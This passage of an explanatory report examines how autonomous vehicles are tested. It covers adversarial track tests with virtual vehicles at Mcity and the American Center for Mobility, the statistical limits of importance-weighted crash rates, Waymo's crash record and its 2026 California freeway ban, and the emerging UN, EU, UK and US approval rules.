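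3. The tester reads the state, picks an attacker and draws its manoeuvre, and the simulator moves the virtual vehicles.
4. The roadside units broadcast each virtual vehicle's position, in the message format that connected cars use to announce themselves.
5. Autoware treats these messages as surrounding traffic, plans a path, and steers, accelerates or brakes the real car.

The radio link adds an average delay of 33 milliseconds. A car travelling at 25 metres per second covers about 0.8 metres in that time. Feng and colleagues consider this delay acceptable. It is unlikely to matter in most encounters, but it could turn a very close miss into a crash or the reverse. A crash in these tests is an overlap between the real car's position and a virtual vehicle's, so the real car is not damaged.

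### The 2023 results

The highway tests used a 4-kilometre loop at the American Center for Mobility in Ypsilanti, Michigan. The urban tests used the Mcity site in Ann Arbor, which has junctions and roundabouts. The first two rows of figures are from Feng and colleagues, and the other two rows are derived from those figures.

| | Highway track | Urban track |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial runs for a relative half-width of 0.3 | 156 | 117 |
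| Natural runs for the same precision | 25 million | 21 million |
| Saving | 160,000 times | 180,000 times |
| Natural crash rate implied by the second row | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per run | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ per run |

Nobody drove the natural runs, which would have covered 100 million kilometres on the highway loop. For their simulations, Feng and colleagues calculated the natural figures from the crash rate. If they did the same for the track, they needed a crash rate for this car in this traffic, which most likely came from the adversarial test itself. The saving would then not be an independent result. If the test missed half the risk, the estimated crash rate would be half the true one, and the calculated saving would be twice as large as the true saving.

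The reduction in testing is also far larger than in simulation, where the learned tester needed 2,100 times fewer runs than natural traffic for three-lane trips of 4 kilometres. This is probably partly because Feng and colleagues simplified the traffic for the track. They expected to need around 10,000 laps with the traffic model fitted to recorded driving, a heavy burden for an academic group, so they replaced that model with randomised versions of the intelligent driver model and MOBIL. More predictable traffic would make it easier to predict which manoeuvres lead to a crash. The tested car was also different, so the simplification may not explain the whole gap.

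As a result, the track tests estimate how often the Lincoln would crash among simplified virtual drivers, which could differ greatly from its crash rate on a Michigan highway. The more than 100,000-fold saving also comes from this simplified traffic, so a developer using realistic traffic should expect a saving closer to the simulated figure. Public accounts have not distinguished between these figures. The headline of Mcity's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) gives a factor of one thousand, while the text gives a 99.99 per cent reduction in miles, a factor of 10,000. The University of Michigan's *Augmented reality at U-M improves driverless vehicle testing* had already reported a range of 1,000 to 100,000 in 2018, years before these experiments.

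### What so few runs can support

It is arithmetically possible to measure a rate of about one in a million with 156 runs. A half-width of 0.3 requires at least about 25 crashes, even if all of them have the same weight, so the car must have crashed in at least about one in six highway runs. For the estimate to be 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, the average weight of a crash must have been 7 × 10⁻⁶ or less.

However, the estimate depends entirely on those tiny weights and on the tester having found every important way to crash. If the tester missed a manoeuvre that made the car crash once per million laps in natural traffic, the true crash rate on the highway track would be over 80 per cent higher than the estimate. The chance of seeing even one such crash in 156 laps would be about 1 in 6,400, and the reported half-width would not reflect the error.

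On the track, Feng and colleagues had no measured natural crash rate to compare with their estimate. They report one estimate for each track, so it is unclear how much the result would vary if they repeated the test. For Mcity, they divide the crashes by type and by speed difference at impact. If there were only a few dozen crashes, some of those categories must contain just a handful.

Feng and colleagues trained the tester in the digital twins before using it with the real car. This affects which manoeuvres the tester favours, though it does not bias the weights. If the real car brakes later than the simulated one, it may crash in situations that are harmless in the twin, and the tester will rarely create those situations. A surrogate that drives more carefully than the car causes the same problem, but tests with the real car provide far fewer runs in which to notice it.

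### What injected vehicles leave out

The Lincoln's software received each vehicle's position directly instead of detecting it with sensors, so the test could not reveal errors such as mistaking a pedestrian for a signpost, losing a car in glare, or detecting a braking vehicle half a second late. Radio messages can also report vehicles that a parked truck would have hidden from the car's sensors. Feng and colleagues replaced Autoware's usual method of locating the car with the high-precision receiver and a detailed map, so the results leave out most errors in estimating the car's own position.

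They drew virtual vehicles into the front camera's images, matched the lighting, and could add rain, snow or fog. Liu and colleagues write that the Mcity platform can feed such images into the car's sensing system instead of sending it a list of objects. That would test the camera software, though a fault might come from the drawing rather than the car. The car's laser scanner would still not detect the virtual vehicles unless the testers also altered its signals.

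A physical target avoids these difficulties. Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla Model 3, running version 12.5.5 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, against a dummy car and a dummy child mounted on low robotic platforms that a car can drive over. The Tesla relied on its own sensors, and the testers added only a satellite receiver to time the platforms' movements. In one test the dummy car turned left across the Tesla's path, and in the other the dummy child crossed the road away from a crosswalk. The Tesla avoided a collision in all ten cases, five in each test, at about 20 miles per hour.

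Ten passes are weak evidence, because even if the cases had been a random sample, they would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The dummies also reacted to the Tesla only until the manoeuvre began. As Liu and colleagues describe the method, the other vehicle then keeps a constant speed whatever the tested car does, which makes the test easier to run on a track. The Tesla test therefore had almost none of the interaction in the Lincoln tests, but it did include perception, which they left out.

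Weather is easier to include with physical equipment. The American Center for Mobility has tested automated vehicles in artificial rain. *Data-Driven ADS Testing at ACM Showcases Real On-Road Scenarios* (Robinson, 2025) describes how the centre collects difficult situations from Detroit's streets, such as blocked lanes and obscured signs, and turns them into controlled track tests. Because these tests are based on recorded events, they are less likely than adversarial testing to find a new kind of failure.

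### Mcity's assessment programme

The Tesla tests belong to a two-part programme that Mcity proposes for independent safety assessment. The first part, the Behavioral Competency Test (originally the Driver Licensing Test), checks separate driving skills. The second, the Driving Intelligence Test, puts the car in continuous adversarial traffic and estimates its crash rate.

Liu and colleagues designed the cut-in test using 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic. They compared the braking each test case would require with how hard human drivers braked. A medium-risk case requires braking as hard as that of the hardest-braking 1 to 10 per cent of drivers, and a high-risk case requires harder braking than that. The test excludes cases that require harder braking than any of the drivers did, which removes unavoidable crashes. Each case runs three times in simulation, and the car fails that skill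 if it collides in any run.

Autoware.Universe, a newer version of the software in the 2023 Lincoln, passed 6 of 14 skill tests in simulation. Among the eight it failed, the car hit a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk in 79 per cent of runs, but crashed in only 2.6 per cent of unprotected left turns. Some of the passes came from excessive caution. For example, the car never hit a vehicle that cut in, but it overreacted in about four runs out of five.

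A pass comes with a stated confidence of 95 per cent. The calculation assumes that a car which passes one case will also pass similar ones, although software can behave differently in similar cases. In the cut-in example, Liu and colleagues set the probability of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. The confidence level therefore describes how thoroughly the tested cases cover the range of cut-ins, provided the assumption holds.

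In about 3,500 simulated laps of Mcity, the Driving Intelligence Test found that the car sometimes stopped permanently in a small roundabout after another vehicle edged towards it. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position, so a fixed set of cases could easily have missed it. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it. In another recurring failure, the car did not slow for aggressive drivers entering a roundabout, because it had the right of way.

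Liu and colleagues then repeated the test with a real Lincoln MKZ among virtual vehicles, again bypassing perception. In one lap, a virtual car ran a red light from the west, and the Lincoln braked but still hit it. The researchers report a variety of crashes consistent with the simulation, but no count of laps or crashes and no crash rate, so the track test cannot confirm the simulated rate of one crash in about 330 miles. A direct check would require 10,000 miles of natural traffic and would provide the comparison that the 2023 tests lacked. It would be feasible, taking about 500 hours at 20 miles per hour.

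According to Mcity, the programme was first used in the real world in late 2023, on an automated shuttle for older and disabled people in Detroit. Michigan Engineering News' *Automated shuttle planned for Detroit starts safety testing at Mcity* describes a plan for several months of tests with physical and virtual obstacles, followed by high-speed tests in Ypsilanti. It also discloses that the university has a financial interest in the shuttle's maker, May Mobility, which matters because the programme offers independent assessment. An opinion article from Mcity in The Hill says that several commercial systems took the licensing test, which exposed faults their developers had to correct, but it names no systems and gives no failure rates. Outside researchers have had remote access to the track since October 2024, so they could now repeat some of this work.

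### Attackers that can be real or virtual

A platform at Tongji University in Shanghai could combine physical targets with reactive attacks. *VP-AutoTest* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes purely virtual vehicles and driverless cars with foam bodies that a remote computer can steer into dangerous positions. The tester receives the tested car's position, speed and acceleration throughout the run, and becomes more aggressive if the car copes well. In one test, an oncoming vehicle sped up from 9 to 12 kilometres per hour as the tested car turned left, and the tested car did not yield.

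With adaptive attacks, the share of hazardous moments, in which a collision was less than 2.5 seconds away, roughly doubled from 2.64 to 5.80 per cent. Cui and colleagues do not weight the results, so the tests cannot provide a natural failure rate. They also do not report results for the foam cars separately, so it is unclear how much of the increase involved attackers that the car had to detect for itself.

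Track tests usually have a safety driver, whose interventions can hide what the software would have done. The Tongji platform copies the scene into a simulator when the safety driver takes over and lets the software continue there. In one left turn, the simulated car passed safely ahead of the oncoming vehicle because the simulated oncoming driver slowed down. Cui and colleagues conclude that the safety driver need not have intervened, but a real oncoming driver might not have slowed down.

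Another test shows why it is useful to include real cars. Three physical and three virtual vehicles crossed a junction using a cooperative driving method that had worked well in simulation. One real car braked more gently than its simulated version, which caused another to make an emergency stop in the middle of the junction. All six vehicles crossed safely, but the simulation had not predicted the stop.

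Some groups search for dangerous situations off the track. In *Open-Source Autonomous Driving System Analysis*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) work with Hongqi electric cars running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Their framework uses reinforcement learning only to propose situations in simulation, and researchers review these before any further experiment. This is safer, but the tester can't respond when the real car behaves differently from the simulation. The paper's main contribution is a way to record each run with the vehicle's condition, software version and settings, so that another team can trace an unexpected result.

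Cui and colleagues also compared mixed tests with fully physical ones in five ordinary situations, including lane changes, roundabouts and left turns. The vehicles' movements in the two kinds of test had correlations of 0.985 to 0.993. The mixed tests showed more oscillation, which the researchers attribute mainly to delays and simplified models of the virtual vehicles. They conclude that the platform is credible, but two runs of the same manoeuvre will usually be highly correlated. The comparison also stretches or compresses time to align the recordings before measuring the correlation. This can hide a half-second delay in braking, which can determine whether an adversarial test ends in a crash.

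## What road records and regulators' rules add

Driving on public roads is the most direct form of representative testing. The traffic is real, so testers don't have to model its natural distribution or weight the results to estimate the crash rate. As in natural simulation, crashes are too rare for testers to measure that rate quickly, and on a road each crash can hurt somebody.

### The mileage argument

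Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel hundreds of millions of miles, and in some cases hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety. They estimated that the fleets of the time would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far, and concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence before release.

Roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 14 years to drive that far. To show that the cars kill 20 per cent fewer people, the fleet would have to drive nearly 8 billion miles, during which about 60 people would die.

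Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has now covered much of the shorter distance. By the end of June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It compares its crashes on surface streets with those of human drivers in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published rates and differences.

| Outcome | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
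|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | about 58 | −95% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. Three serious crashes are compatible with a long-run average of up to about nine over the same distance, and even nine would be 85 per cent fewer than expected.

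The choice of benchmark matters more. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74 per cent. The airbag figures show an 82 per cent reduction with no such adjustment. Waymo has an interest in the result, but the crashes come from reports that federal rules require, and outsiders can download the data and repeat the analysis.

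The human drivers in the comparison include drunk and distracted ones, so beating their average is easier than matching the careful and competent driver that the avoidability audits use as their standard.

The record is also consistent with Kalra and Paddock's argument, because Waymo collected these miles by carrying passengers after it had decided that the cars were safe enough to release.

### A new version, a new city and the rarest crashes

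Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software releases. If a new release doubled the injury crash rate, from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles, and drove the last 20 million miles of the record, the pooled total would still show a reduction of about 81 per cent. An analyst who looked at those 20 million miles separately would find about 27 injury crashes, compared with about 13 expected at the old rate. Chance alone would produce such an excess less than one time in 1,000. The operator of a fleet that drives millions of miles a week can therefore detect a doubling fairly soon, but only after the extra crashes have happened.

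Results from one city don't transfer directly to another. Waymo's injury crash rate ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate is 90 per cent below the benchmark in San Francisco and 65 per cent below it in Los Angeles, mostly because the benchmarks differ between the two cities. In Atlanta, the 8.6 million miles driven include only about seven injury crashes. None of the five areas in the analysis gets much snow, so the record provides almost no evidence about driving in a Minneapolis winter.

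The mileage argument still holds for the rarest outcomes. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. Estimating its rate of serious-injury crashes to within 30 per cent, at 90 per cent confidence, would take about 30 such crashes. At three per 271 million miles, that would require 2.7 billion miles, ten times the present record.

Adversarial tests can examine new releases and rare crashes before anyone is exposed to them, but estimating a crash rate from these tests requires a different kind of road data.

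### Errors in the rare tail

The importance weights depend on p(a|s), which researchers usually estimate by counting what drivers did in recorded traffic. These counts soon become reliable for common actions, but dangerous actions are rare, so some of the least certain probabilities have the most influence on the estimated crash rate.

Suppose drivers in a certain state make a dangerous cut-in twice in every 1,000 chances, and researchers have 2,000 recordings of that state. On average, they would find four cut-ins. In about 24 per cent of data sets this size, they would find two or fewer and conclude that the cut-in is at most half as common as it really is. In about 2 per cent, they would find none. If they then set p to zero, every simulated crash that begins with this cut-in would have a weight of zero and add nothing to the estimate.

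Now suppose a developer uses a value of p that is half the true one. A weighted test estimates 1.0 crash per million miles, of which 0.6 follow the cut-in and 0.4 have other causes. The true rate is

2 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.6 crashes per million miles

With a relative half-width of 0.3, the developer would report a range of 0.7 to 1.3, which excludes the true rate. Nine times as many runs would narrow the range to between 0.9 and 1.1, making the wrong estimate look more certain. Errors in how often cut-ins occur also multiply. If each of those 0.6 crashes needed two such cut-ins in succession, both twice as common as the data suggest, the true rate would be 4 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 2.8.

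An incorrect frequency of cut-ins can even change which of two versions looks safer. Suppose the version above is compared with another that has 0.1 crashes per million miles after the cut-in and 1.1 from other causes. The first looks safer, at 1.0 against 1.2, but the correct frequency of cut-ins raises its rate to 1.6 and the second version's to only 1.3.

A natural simulation has the same error, but better road data can reveal it. To measure the frequency of the cut-in with a relative half-width of 0.3, researchers need about 30 examples, or 15,000 recordings of the state. A natural test requires the same number of crashes to measure the crash rate that precisely. Importance sampling therefore replaces counting crashes with counting the dangerous actions that lead to them. These actions are also rare, but much more common than crashes, so the saving can still be very large.

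More data won't help if it comes from traffic unlike what the autonomous vehicle will face. People may behave differently around a driverless taxi than around each other, for instance by cutting in more boldly because they expect it to yield. A company with a large fleet can measure how drivers behave near its own cars. Waymo records its crashes with a wide array of sensors, whereas public data contain little detail about individual human crashes. Outside researchers are therefore at a disadvantage in estimating how often people act dangerously near driverless cars, which is the part of the distribution that matters most.

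### Comparing simulated crashes with recorded ones

The best way to check a simulated crash rate would be to predict the rate before a release and then count crashes on the road. The evidence so far is weaker. Liu and colleagues matched Michigan's crash rate only after tuning their simulation to the state's records. The regulatory driver models also match real drivers poorly in recorded near-crashes, which is a reason to doubt simulated near-miss rates that depend on such models.

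Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. In simulation, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

The second figure is more informative. A car that keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights avoids many crashes by not starting them, but a car in the responding role has to cope with somebody else's mistake. However, human drivers crashed in every case in the set, so it can't include situations that people handle well and the software does not. This favours the software, just as testing a new software version only on the old one's failures favours the new version. The comparison also doesn't test the simulator's accuracy, since nobody knows what the real software would have done in Chandler.

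Waymo's road record could support a stronger check. About 183 injury crashes give a 95 per cent margin of roughly 15 per cent, precise enough to detect a simulated rate that is half the true one. The mix of crashes can be checked too. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes (88), but only about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. A simulator that put most of the remaining risk at intersections would mislead engineers about what to fix, even if its total were correct.

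### Closed freeways in California

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them on 11 November. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them.

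Waymo had already recalled more than 3,800 cars in June, after its cars drove into freeway work zones at least 13 times (ABC7 San Francisco, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis*, 2026). Some had passed signs saying the ramp was closed (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). The company had paused freeway rides in May and resumed them later in the year, but the department found that the fixes had not worked. In November, Waymo issued two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes, with a remedy still in development, and one for intersections where a person directs traffic (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*).

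The highway tester that Feng and colleagues built could not have found this fault, because it can only change the speeds and lanes of other cars. It can't close a ramp or put cones across a lane. Using a defensive mixture, which draws some actions from natural traffic, doesn't help, because the simulator's natural traffic has no road works either.

A test that counts only collisions would have missed the fault even with cones in the simulator, since the Route 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries, according to Waymo. Waymo's crash comparison would also miss such an incident because it covers only crashes on surface streets.

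The patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 are a partial exception. A tester could make a simulated car slow down and weave across the lanes as a patrol car does during a traffic break. But the software would detect only an odd driver, and overtaking an odd driver can be reasonable. Testing for the real fault requires a simulated police vehicle with its lights on and a rule that counts overtaking it as a failure.

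Engineers can add closed lanes to the starting conditions and count entering one as a failure. A tester could then search for the arrangement of signs, cones and lighting that the car handles worst. Estimating a failure rate would also require data on how often each arrangement occurs. But someone has to think of road works first. Ordinary driving exposed the fault without anyone having to anticipate it, though this happened on open freeways with passengers on board.

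### The United Nations rules

Regulators have to decide how much of each kind of evidence to require. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulation adopted the two texts that make up the main international framework (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a model for national law. Regulation No. 185 sets common terms for approving vehicles, so that countries applying it can recognise each other's approvals.

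Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News (2026) had expected the new rules to take effect about a month after the vote.

Manufacturers will have to show, using simulation, track tests and real-world trials, that their system drives at least as well as a competent human. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* covers performance in ordinary, critical and failure situations. However, the requirement to cover critical situations does not in itself require a tester that reacts to the car rather than a fixed list of dangerous situations.

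The draft rules also set no single performance threshold, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). They rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to release.

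This approach allows a weighted crash rate as one piece of evidence, but a low rate would not be enough for approval. The manufacturer would also have to convince an assessor that the natural distribution, the surrogate and the simulator are good enough. A June 2026 proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. A developer whose tester controls only the movements of other cars would then have to declare that limitation, and an assessor could ask about conditions the tester leaves out, such as road works.

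### National and European rules

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which the Commission amended in March 2026, already sets binding rules for approving fully automated vehicles in the European Union. The approval authority runs its own tests, and the Commission's research centre, the JRC (2025), has issued guidance on them. The 2022 text gives an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation but allows manufacturers to use other measures. At 30 miles per hour, this target is one death per 300 million miles, and demonstrating it by driving alone would take about 900 million miles without a death. A manufacturer can't do that before approval, so it needs an indirect estimate. A weighted crash rate is an obvious candidate, but the target doesn't settle whether an authority should believe it.

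In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated vehicles to drive at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. The Act's standard does not prescribe a testing method, so it does not require adversarial tests or guarantee that a weighted crash rate will count as evidence. China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the country's regulation builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions. If it keeps the draft's structure, it will combine simulation, track tests and road trials, as the draft does.

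The United States relies much more on what happens after release. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal approval test for automated driving requires adversarial scenarios or a set number of representative miles. No federal approval decision could therefore use a weighted crash rate. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does require companies to report crashes, and in 2026 it sought to renew that requirement in a streamlined form.

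The US also took part in drafting the global regulation. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that countries in the agreement are expected to begin adopting some or all of such a regulation, or to explain why they can't. The US seems unlikely to adopt demanding new tests quickly, because federal policy is to reduce the regulatory burden on manufacturers, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

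States can require more through their permits. Before Waymo returns to California's freeways, the state wants proof that the company's cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Gathering that proof from incident-free freeway miles would take a long time, and until the state lifts its ban, Waymo can drive those miles in California only with a human behind the wheel. Targeted tests with closed lanes and police vehicles could provide much of the proof sooner.
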